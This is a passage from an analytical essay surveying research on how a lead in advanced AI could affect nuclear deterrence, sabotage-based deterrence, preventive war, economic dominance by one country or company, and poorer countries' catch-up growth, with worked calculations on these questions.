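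A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose an attack destroys a country's entire nuclear arsenal except one fully loaded submarine, and the attacker's missile defense has a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead. On average, two would still get through. If the chances are independent, the probability of stopping all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. To raise that probability to 99 percent, the defense would need about a 99.995 percent chance of stopping each warhead.

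In practice, interceptors would not fail independently, because a decoy that fools one may fool all of them. The attacker might therefore escape unharmed or lose dozens of cities, and it would not know which until the missiles were in the air.

### Finding the weapons

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay under water for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, which are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy says that AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Underwater drones could join the search. But covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones. Most can't run for long, and some would have to work in waters where the enemy could destroy them. The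 enemy could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries could move submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could follow.

A technological lead has made submarines easier to track in the past. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy could often follow Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviets were slow to adapt. Even so, the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in one attack.

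AI would probably help more with finding the trucks. The United States collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could use them to narrow down where each truck might be. In most unclassified studies, the attacker then bombards that whole area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area requires fewer warheads. Even if the defender is far behind in AI, it can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks, and move the real ones at night and at higher speeds.

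*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost rather than physics has kept countries from finding everything. Pimpale expects AI to make satellites so cheap that a large fleet could watch the whole world by radar, day and night and in any weather. These satellites would search for trucks and submarine wakes. Others could use lasers to find even stationary submarines within 200 meters of the surface, though only in clear weather. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal a submarine only for a while, and that underwater drones would have to follow it from then on. His plan therefore depends on drones that almost never lose a target, and Winter-Levy thinks this kind of tracking faces some of the worst physical limits.

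### Blocking the order to fire

Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to disable a nuclear command system, and the hardest to assess. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command centers. Some countries have command bunkers 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Fearon recommends that countries isolate their nuclear systems from outside networks much more thoroughly than they do now. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack an early-warning system outright, though he thinks AI as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos could confuse or delay one.

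An attacker would also find it hard to test its malware. If the enemy discovered a test on its own network, it might think a nuclear attack had begun, so the attacker would have to practice on a model of a system it knows little about.

Even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation, because the weapons would still exist. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may have ordered commanders to retaliate if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a retaliatory strike automatically if the leadership appeared to be gone.

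### Shooting down the rest

Most land-based missiles take less than 30 minutes to fly between Russia or China and the United States. They travel at about twenty times the speed of sound, alongside decoys that cost less than the interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, Washington is discussing spending perhaps $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defense that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

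Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defense cheaper than attack. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, which favors the attacker. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. But that is a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one by the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost as much as the missile it was meant to stop, and the defender would still need extra interceptors for decoys.

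Pimpale's figures suggest that even the tenfold cut is optimistic. He reports that research and administration account for roughly half to 70 percent of spending at two American rocket companies, and production for the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production. Pimpale has some evidence that production costs could fall, since an instrument that helps satellites orient themselves can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. A country whose economy had far outgrown its rivals' might also be able to pay more per interceptor than they paid per missile.

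Even a perfect missile defense would not stop weapons that arrive by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and that a frightened government could smuggle small nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities and hide them there. That might restore deterrence, but it would also make an accident or a theft more likely.

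### Whether a leader would try it

No country can rehearse the destruction of another's nuclear arsenal. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if his advisers told him that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. He would have to wonder whether the AI had identified every decoy, and he could find out only by launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps have to work together for the first time.

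This is a good reason to think a cautious president would refuse. It is weaker if the AI has been right about everything else for two years, including questions that every human expert got wrong. The president might then trust it more than he has ever trusted a general.

The leading country might also accept an attack that left some of its enemy's nuclear weapons intact. Most academic experts hold that destroying 90 percent of an enemy's weapons would bring no useful victory, because losing even a few cities would be so terrible. But American governments have long planned to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and they see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. If rivals believed the leading country could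 carry out such an attack, it might get its way without launching anything.

Speed matters as much as the final level of technology. Winter-Levy says that dangerous periods arise when AI improves faster than the threatened country can respond. Better AI analysis of existing intelligence could give an attacker an advantage that nobody else notices. Satellite fleets and missile defenses are visible and usually take years to build. An attacker must therefore rely mostly on software to keep the advantage of surprise, but it needs hardware its rival can see to be nearly certain of success. A very fast intelligence explosion might shorten the time needed to build that hardware, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani both accept that this could change their conclusion.

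### Wonder weapons

All the methods so far extend things that armies already do, but superintelligence might also invent something that nobody has thought of. Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND put this danger first in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (Mitre, 2025). He asked what Washington would do if a company announced a model that could replace a million of the world's best programmers at the touch of a button. He also warned of "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). The first country to have such a weapon might be able to use it before anyone else understood what it was.

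*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the weapons that a lead in AI might produce into two groups. Some would give a country great power without affecting its rivals' nuclear arsenals, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed all their power grids. Others would defeat nuclear deterrence itself, such as by revealing the location of every submarine. Even a weapon that left the arsenals intact could be very dangerous. A government whose power grid had been destroyed would have to decide whether to start a nuclear war over it, and if it didn't, the attacker could target its banks or ports next.

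They also list a "fog of war machine", an AI that fills the enemy's sensors with elaborate deceptions, among the weapons that could undermine deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains that the RAND researcher Edward Geist uses the same phrase for a reason to expect deterrence to survive, which is that a country could use such deception to hide its missiles from an attacker. Both uses are possible, but deception seems to favor the country trying to preserve its weapons, since it needs to hide only a few and the attacker has to find them all.

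Fearon thinks talk of wonder weapons can become speculation without limits. If someone may assume that AI can do anything physics allows, including brainwashing a foreign president, no defense will ever be good enough. He adds that racing to get such powers first would then make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with them. Like Bauschard, he also stresses that a brilliant design must still be turned into a weapon, by people who will disagree about thousands of smaller questions.

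Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Nobody could have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is now a real danger. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence in any particular list of countermeasures, but it is no reason to think that a wonder weapon is likely or would arrive during a lead of a few months.

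### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to act before they know whether such weapons will appear. They argue that a state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project, first by hacking it to disrupt its training and eventually perhaps by bombing its data centers. Since every state knows this, none will dare to try for dominance. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and give other states some view of what happens inside them.

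This theory assumes that China thinks its nuclear weapons would not protect it from American superintelligence, since otherwise it would have no reason to sabotage an American project. It also assumes that American nuclear weapons would not deter China from bombing American data centers. Both could be true, because a weapon that deters today may fail later. But a Chinese government that agreed with Fearon would have much less reason to attack.

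Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely the theory is to work if the United States is ahead:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only America has superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happens, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

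Multiplying these gives a 25 percent chance that sabotage restrains the leader. The same estimates imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's sabotage does serious damage and America does not back down. The theory would therefore produce a confrontation between nuclear powers, though not necessarily nuclear war, in two cases for every three in which it works. The percentages are Delaney's personal judgments, and this ratio depends entirely on his guess about how America would react.

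Delaney also replies to criticisms of the theory, drawing in part on a response by Hendrycks and a co-author. One criticism is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is a single event, but AI improves gradually, and America could keep adding computers without ever taking a step big enough to justify a war. The reply is that threats can work without a clear limit. Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, and they are more careful because of it. China could also start with small cyberattacks to show how seriously it took the matter. This would work better if AI took years to become dangerous, because each side would have time to learn how the other reacts, whereas over a few weeks one side might cross the other's limit before knowing where it was.

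Another problem for the theory is that America could hide its project underground or spread the work over many places. Supporters answer that today's data centers are large and few, so moving the work would be slow and expensive and might give China time to catch up. China might also plant hidden flaws in American AI, or just claim to have done so, which would make American generals reluctant to rely on it. If that failed, China could explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics across much of the country, but it would be doing so to prevent a danger that might never have come.

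Critics worry most about escalation. If China fired missiles at a data center on American soil, the United States might respond in kind. Delaney notes that China would probably begin with cyberattacks, which would leave time to negotiate. Delaney adds that a government frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI.

Cyberattacks would be effective only if countries left their AI projects somewhat exposed. Delaney says that people who favor this kind of deterrence should therefore oppose the highest level of computer security for those projects. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want strong security to stop terrorists and small hostile states from stealing powerful AI, and a weakness that let Chinese agents damage a model might also let someone else copy it.

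### War while power is shifting

A government may start a *preventive war* because it expects its rival to be much stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Unlike today, China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so this example suggests that leaders often let a rival grow stronger even when stopping it would be fairly safe.

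Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: losing the race, war, and everyone losing control of the AI. War could come before any country achieved dominance. Governments cannot measure the military power a new AI brings as easily as they can count missiles and aircraft. Each side may therefore believe that it would win a war, especially if one has secretly hacked the other's weapons. During a crisis, a government that merely suspects its nuclear forces have become vulnerable may fire them early.

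Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war over AI. Many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. An attack might not destroy the rival's program, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war to stop people from running computers, although the United States did risk it in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would become much more likely if a government could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. A crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, would be especially dangerous then.

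Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30 percent chance that America will dominate them for good if they wait. Suppose they also think that bombing American data centers would remove this danger but bring a 10 percent chance of nuclear war. If avoiding these two outcomes is all they care about, they will attack unless they consider nuclear war at least three times as bad as American domination. If Fearon is right, the true chance of domination may be close to zero and the attack would be a terrible mistake, but the leaders would act on their own estimate.

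Aschenbrenner's plan to get far ahead and then offer China a deal depends on avoiding war during this period. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume America could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then either intimidate China or disarm it with acceptable losses. Aschenbrenner does, however, expect a country that is falling behind to be tempted to attack, so the clear lead meant to persuade China to negotiate could also provoke it to attack.

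Efforts to protect a nuclear arsenal can create new dangers. Missile trucks that drive faster are more likely to crash. A government that fears hackers may let junior officers launch weapons without orders from the capital. One that fears a surprise attack may decide to fire as soon as its radars show incoming missiles, even though the alarm could be false. The United States and the Soviet Union had decades to work out hotlines and other precautions, but Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also contributed to the Perry World House collection, warns that AI could change the military situation within weeks or months.

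Winter-Levy and Lalwani want officials to be more careful about saying that the first country to get advanced AI will have a wonder weapon. China's leaders may feel vulnerable when an American president says that whoever wins AI wins, even if China's nuclear forces are secure.

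## Whether one country could outgrow all the others

A country might come to dominate the others without attacking anyone if its economy grew much faster than theirs. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), leaving aside whether rivals would use force to stop it. Wealth alone does not overcome nuclear deterrence, since even a country as poor as North Korea can deter much richer ones with its nuclear weapons. But a country with a large enough economy might be able to pay for defenses that overcome it.

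### Why a lead might widen

The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one. If both grow by 2 percent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century, because equal percentage growth leaves relative sizes unchanged.

Davidson expects growth to speed up once AGI and robots can do nearly all work. Today a company can use its profits to buy more machines, but it has to compete with other companies for a limited number of workers. If machines can do the work, the company can buy more workers too. Those workers then build more machines and invent better ones, so the economy grows faster as it gets larger.

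Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by then. If growth never accelerates much more than that, the starting premise of Davidson's argument is false.

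He illustrates accelerating growth with this formula:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is the size of the economy at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. At any moment, the economy's growth rate is k times its current size. If k is 0.001, an economy of 25 units starts out growing by 2.5 percent a year and an economy of 20 units by 2 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
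|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 50 | 33 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 39 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 39.9 | 10,000 | 99 | 101 |

The smaller economy is always ten years behind the larger one. It reaches 25 units in year 10 and would reach 1,000 in year 49. A ten-year delay makes little difference when economies grow by 2 percent a year, but it leaves the smaller economy far behind by year 39.9, when the larger one is doubling in less than three weeks.

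In year 40 the denominator reaches zero and the formula gives an infinite output. No real economy can produce that, so the model must break down earlier, when energy, materials or construction time limits growth. The lead could still become enormous before then. Davidson calculates that a country with one and a half times its rival's output is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3 percent. If output eventually doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would equal seven doublings, and the leader's economy would be 128 times as large as its rival's. He thinks an economy at the limits of technology might double in weeks.

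### Trade and supply chains

Countries that trade with one another grow together, so Davidson accepts that the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of a country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while other countries continued to trade with one another, and all had similar AI, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader therefore needs more than half of world output, by itself or with its allies.

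He thinks the United States might outgrow all other countries by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, and a similar eightfold gain relative to everyone else would give the United States about 70 percent of world output, or China about two thirds. The comparison is weak because more than two of those four centuries came before the steam engine, and Britain never came close to producing half of the world's output.

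A bloc could start from a stronger position than a single country. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce 50.5 percent of the world's output. But if Australia, with 1.5 percent, changed sides, the countries outside the bloc would have 51 percent, so they would have a strong reason to offer Australia a better deal.

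A bloc with a bare majority of world output would also take a long time to become dominant. By the same formula, a bloc that has 51 percent and starts out growing at 3 percent a year is only about 16 months ahead of everyone else. It would not become ten times as large as the rest of the world combined until its output was doubling in less than a month.

No country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and an American economy cut off from those machines would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson replies that the loss might be brief. Suppose that ending trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had produced more than half of world output would still do so, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten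 to leave in order to negotiate terms that let it keep trading and still pull ahead.

This reply assumes that both sides lose equally and that fast growth soon resumes. But a country that could no longer make its best chips might lose what was speeding up its growth, while its rivals would lose only a supplier they could eventually replace.

### Whether the technology would spread

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries that are behind can copy what the leading country had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. Even an announcement can reveal what works. When OpenAI presented its o1 model, it published a graph showing how the model improved when it spent more computing power on an answer. Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to build.

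The leader's own companies would spread its technology by selling it. Suppose an American company sells a new robot to a Brazilian one. Both gain from the sale, but other Brazilian companies can then take the robot apart and learn to make their own. America's future share of world output falls, and the company that sold the robot bears little of that loss. To prevent this, the government would have to forbid profitable sales even to friendly countries, making its own citizens poorer for a while. Davidson can imagine a small group that has seized power with obedient AI trying this in order to dominate, or an alliance of democracies trying it to leave authoritarian countries behind. He sees American controls on chip exports as a first step toward the second.

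He also expects much of the new industry to be abroad from the start, because most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside the United States. American AI would be worth the most where it could direct them. An American company might therefore sell its AI's services to a German manufacturer, whose staff would follow the AI's instructions and build robots with their existing machines. Those robots would build the next generation, also in Germany, where the government could tax it. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Banning such sales would cost American companies a lot of revenue and could send their customers to Chinese competitors.

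Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, disagreed in the comments on the essay. He argued that leaks, spying and imitation happen only as fast as people can do them. If AI made progress a hundred times faster in the leading country, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at the old pace. A German engineer who needed two years to understand an American robot would then produce a copy that was, by the same measure, 200 years out of date. He also argued that when AIs do all the research, no human employee knows the secrets, so foreign governments have nobody to bribe and nowhere to place a spy. He expects it to be much easier to stop AIs from leaking secrets than to stop a whole industry of people.

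That is plausible for spies, but a rival could still steal the AI itself, as Aschenbrenner fears. Kokotajlo answers that the leader's AI would be better at stopping hackers as well. His argument also requires the AIs to be loyal.

Davidson agrees that spying would decline, but he thinks companies reveal more through sales and publications than spies steal. He also thinks the imitators would probably have help from AI. German firms could rent American AI or use somewhat worse Chinese AI, and copying a product should be easier than inventing one, even for AI. If AI's very fast improvement ended years before robots finished spreading, other countries could catch up in AI and then in industry. Kokotajlo expects the two periods to overlap, so the leader would own most of the world's useful machinery before anyone else had comparable AI.

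They also disagreed about who would profit from factories abroad. Kokotajlo pointed out that Europeans built many mines, railways and factories in Africa, India and the Americas, but this did not make the people living there powerful. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but he thought some foreign companies would be able to bargain. ASML, for example, could refuse a bad offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and work with the runner-up. This works only if there is a runner-up, and Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader might be able to sabotage its rivals for years.

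### The danger of setting a precedent

If a bloc outgrows everyone else, its members learn that a smaller bloc could do the same to them. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. If a bare majority split off each time, only two people would be left in the bloc after seven rounds. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, because the next one could leave them out.

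Davidson gives four reasons the bloc might form anyway. Its members might accept the risk, as people who plot a coup do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, and doubt that any smaller group would find an equally strong reason to exclude them. AI might help them make credible commitments never to split. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government can stop half its economy from breaking away. He finds the shared ideology and the single government the most convincing. A government can hold a country together, but America's allies would have to rely on a feeling of common purpose that can change with an election.

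He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He does not know whether it would make that effort.

### Claiming the solar system

Even a country that had outgrown all the others might lose its lead. Technology may have limits, and once the leader reached them, others could catch up. Davidson thinks resources in space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have far more energy than all the others could get on Earth.

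If two countries have equal amounts of land and one is nine times as rich because its technology is better, they will become equally rich once the other has learned everything there is to learn. But if the richer country has meanwhile built nine tenths of all the solar collectors that will ever fit around the sun, it will stay nine times as rich, because the poorer country could know how to build more collectors and still have no room for them.

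In this example the leader takes only a share of space equal to its share of output. Davidson is unsure whether it could take more. A country with 60 percent of world output might get 60 percent of the solar system, or the first to arrive might be able to claim nearly everything. Rivals who expected the leader to claim nearly everything would have a strong reason to resist while they still could, unless the leader found a way to guarantee their independence. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space but provides no way to stop a country that ignores it.

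### A company that outgrows the world

A company might be better placed than a country to keep its inventions to itself, because its managers can refuse sales that help competitors. Davidson considers a company that gets a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating research first and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would control nearly all of the world's intellectual work but very few of its factories.

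He estimates the world's productive physical capital, such as machines and buildings, at about $400 trillion, far too much for the company to buy. Suppose instead that the company acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories that can build more of themselves, and that it has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. If its capital doubles every month, it will end with $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. If the competitor needs only six months, the capital must double about every three weeks to reach the same total.

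Davidson estimated that such capital would take about a year to double when AGI first arrived, so nine doublings would take about nine years. He later decided that the race should start from the more powerful AI available after an intelligence explosion, which makes faster doubling more likely. He still thinks that a company could do this but probably wouldn't, because it would have to keep its own government from intervening throughout those months while becoming an industrial power that could equip an army.

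### When early leads last

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, examines when an early lead in AGI fades and when it keeps growing. The report's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, with three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, and then the gaps begin to affect one another. While hardware is plentiful, two equations describe what happens each year:

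change in quality gap = (a × quality gap) + (b × use gap)

change in use gap = (c × quality gap) + (d × use gap)

If a and d are negative, each gap tends to close because the follower copies the leader. The number b measures how much a country learns about improving AI by using it widely, and c measures how much people's use of AI grows when it improves. The lead fades if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b × c.

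Suppose copying alone would shrink each gap by 20 percent a year. Then a and d are both −0.2, and their product is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the lead fades. If b and c are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower copies just as fast. Sytsma calls a lead that grows this way a decisive economic advantage. Such a lead can arise without an intelligence explosion, which in this model means that a is positive, so better AI directly widens the lead in AI.

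A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first. But a richer country can buy more chips and power stations, use its AI more widely, learn more and become richer still. The shortage may then hurt the follower more, because it can't afford the chips and power stations it needs.

In 4,000 simulations with different values for these numbers, the lead faded only 20 to 24 percent of the time, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. The leader reached at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 39 to 46 percent of simulations with a three-month head start, and in 58 to 62 percent with a two-year head start.

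These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for a, b and c, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma picked a at random from between −0.3 and 0.5, which built an intelligence explosion into five eighths of the simulated worlds. Because there is no historical evidence about b and c, Sytsma drew them from anywhere between 0 and 1, and most combinations in that range are high enough to make the lead grow when hardware is plentiful. Someone who expected AI to spread like earlier technologies would choose other ranges and find that leads usually fade.

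The comparison between different kinds of lead depends less on those choices. Of the 2,024 simulations that ended in a hundredfold gap, 96 percent involved an intelligence explosion. Sytsma reran them with the follower restricting the leader's access to chips and supplies and slowing its research once the leader was five times as rich. A medium-strength effort prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 6 percent of those with one. Acting earlier usually worked better. The follower would need to control something the leader could not do without, as China does with magnets.

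Unlike Davidson's leader, the leader in this model does not need half the world's output, partly because the model leaves out trade in goods between the blocs. The model also assumes that AI can do every human job and always obeys. In both Davidson's account and this model, the outcome depends on whether rivals can copy AI and robots faster than the leader can improve them.

### Countries without frontier AI

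Very few countries have a company that builds frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the other countries have more to fear than American workers do, even if AI is safe and does what its makers want. American voters can make their government tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, an option that voters in Portugal, for example, don't have.

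Other countries may not even be able to buy the best AI. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos were all American, and the American government objected when the company wanted to include foreign ones. A later executive order gave the government up to 30 days with new frontier models before their public release. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start. Leicht also attributes the worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 to the Trump administration's use of its export powers. These events count against Davidson's expectation that American companies would sell their AI everywhere by default, since the companies wanted to sell and the government stopped them. The delays were short, but similar delays would matter more if AI progress sped up.

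Leicht thinks countries on the periphery would keep growing at about their present pace while the leaders grew much faster. They would not become poor by today's standards, but they would gradually have less to sell that the leaders wanted. In some fields they would be worse off immediately. A bank or a power company needs AI that can defend it against AI attacks, so a model that was good enough last year may be useless this year.

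Leicht thinks such countries would make matters worse by building their own AI and protecting it from foreign competition. If French companies had to use inferior French AI, their products would become too expensive to sell abroad, and the government would have to protect those companies too, and then their suppliers. South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries and later competed successfully abroad, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. A country that protected its AI industry today would be trying to catch up with foreign rivals whose lead was growing ever faster.

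Leicht proposes that these countries offer land, electricity and political support for American data centers in return for a guaranteed share of the AI that runs there. An American government that broke the agreement would lose the use of the expensive chips in those data centers. Countries could also specialize in things that AI makes more valuable, such as Dutch chip-making machines, Korean memory chips or German and Japanese manufacturing.

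The strength of such bargains depends on how much America needs them. A host country can cut off the power to a data center, but the American company can stop updating the AI, and chips lose value quickly when better ones arrive every few months. Leicht admits that no such position lasts forever, but a country could use the income from it to prepare for the next change.

### Late arrival in poor countries

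In 1800, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's. Today it is about a twenty-fifth, according to Rafael Latham-Proença's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay for the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving. The technology of the industrial revolution reached Mali late and incompletely, and Latham-Proença expects AI to arrive late too. He compares the result to a bicycle race in which the leader starts down a hill and a gap of 30 seconds becomes a much greater distance, though the riders behind are pedaling just as hard.

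He gives several reasons for the delay. AI will probably automate office work first, and poor countries have less of it. Robots are expensive, and poor countries pay higher interest on loans. They also lack reliable electricity and factories that new robots would fit into. Low wages also reduce the savings from automation. A robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000.

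Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, estimates the delay at ten years. Poor countries got the internet, personal computers and mobile phones about six to eight years after rich ones, and he adds a few years because poor countries also used these technologies less once they had them. As a check, he supposes that machines cost ten times as much relative to labor in a poor country and that machine costs halve every three years. Automation then takes 3 × log2(10), or about ten years, to become worthwhile there.

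In his main scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2 to 18 percent a year over 15 years, and poor countries get the same boost of 16 percentage points ten years later. He measures the effect of the delay by comparing a poor country with the same country if it had adopted AI at once. The ratio between the two incomes settles at e^(0.16 × 10), or about 5. Ten years after the leaders have finished automating, the 5.4 billion people in developing countries other than China have about a fifth of the income they could have had.

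The result depends heavily on the 18 percent figure, which comes from another economic model of full automation. If machines took over only half of the work people do now, growth in the leading economies would reach 7.7 percent and the ratio would be about 1.8. The calculation leaves out trade and migration, which could make the loss smaller or larger. It also assumes that poor countries eventually get the whole boost from automation, although Mali did not get the whole boost from the industrial revolution.

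After that, the gap could stay as it is, close as growth slows in the leading countries, or keep widening if their growth never stops accelerating. It could also close because poor countries start to grow faster than rich ones. Coefficient Giving considers this the best outcome but warns against counting on it, because poor countries can copy ideas for free but have to pay for robots.

For a family in Mali, how soon the robots arrive could matter more than whether they come from America or China. The rivalry might still affect the wait. A bloc that kept its technology at home to outgrow its rivals would lengthen it, while two powers competing for African customers might shorten it by selling robots on easy credit.

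## Whether abundance would remove the reasons for conflict

If AI makes every country much richer, governments may have less to fight about, even if some countries grow faster than others. Scott Alexander expects today's quarrels to become pointless once AI produces that much wealth. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes a more precise argument that does not require anyone to have everything they want. He presented it in a 2018 talk and returned to it in a 2024 essay, both titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*.

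### A share of a vast total

Two states that divide a fixed stock of resources can gain only at each other's expense. Suppose each has 50 units and the total grows from 100 to 150. Both can now gain, but if one takes 90 percent, the other is left with 15 units, down from 50. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, to 100,000, the state left with 10 percent has 10,000 units, 200 times what it started with. An equal split would give each state 50,000.

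Drexler argues that going from 50,000 to 90,000 would then matter much less to a government than securing the first 50,000, and that grabbing more would provoke a conflict in which it could lose everything. He therefore expects a sensible government to aim for a division that other governments find reasonably fair.

The argument assumes *logarithmic utility*, meaning that every doubling of resources is equally valuable. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. With *linear utility*, every extra dollar is equally valuable, so the second gain is worth a thousand times as much as the first.

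*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. It holds that both would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of all power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. A government with linear utility would value the two equally.

### How much risk a bigger share is worth

Drexler does not say how likely a conflict must be before greed stops being worthwhile. The following calculation illustrates this using his set-up, but the probabilities are not his. In it, two states have equal holdings, and total resources are about to grow by a factor of G. They can split the new total equally, or one of them can try to take 90 percent. If the attempt leads to conflict, both are left with what they have now.

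Count everything in multiples of a state's present holdings. An equal split gives it G, and 90 percent gives it 1.8G, because 90 is 1.8 times 50. Conflict gives it 1. If p is the chance of conflict, a state with logarithmic utility is indifferent between the two plans when

(1 − p) × ln(1.8G) + p × ln(1) = ln(G)

Since ln(1) is zero, p = 1 − ln(G) / ln(1.8G). If resources grow by half, p is 1 − 0.405/0.993, or about 59 percent. If they grow a thousandfold, p is 1 − 6.908/7.496, or about 8 percent, so the state should accept a fair split unless it is at least 92 percent sure the grab will succeed.

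With linear utility, the state is indifferent when (1 − p) × 1.8G + p = G, so p = 0.8G / (1.8G − 1). Then p, the greatest risk worth taking, falls only from 71 percent to 44 percent.

Many people dislike risk more than logarithmic utility implies. On the scale economists use for risk aversion, linear utility scores 0 and logarithmic utility scores 1, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that US federal guidelines for weighing costs and benefits assume 1.4. The table adds a case with a score of 1.4. Its last column assumes instead that the enlarged total survives conflict and that a state whose grab fails still gets 10 percent of it.

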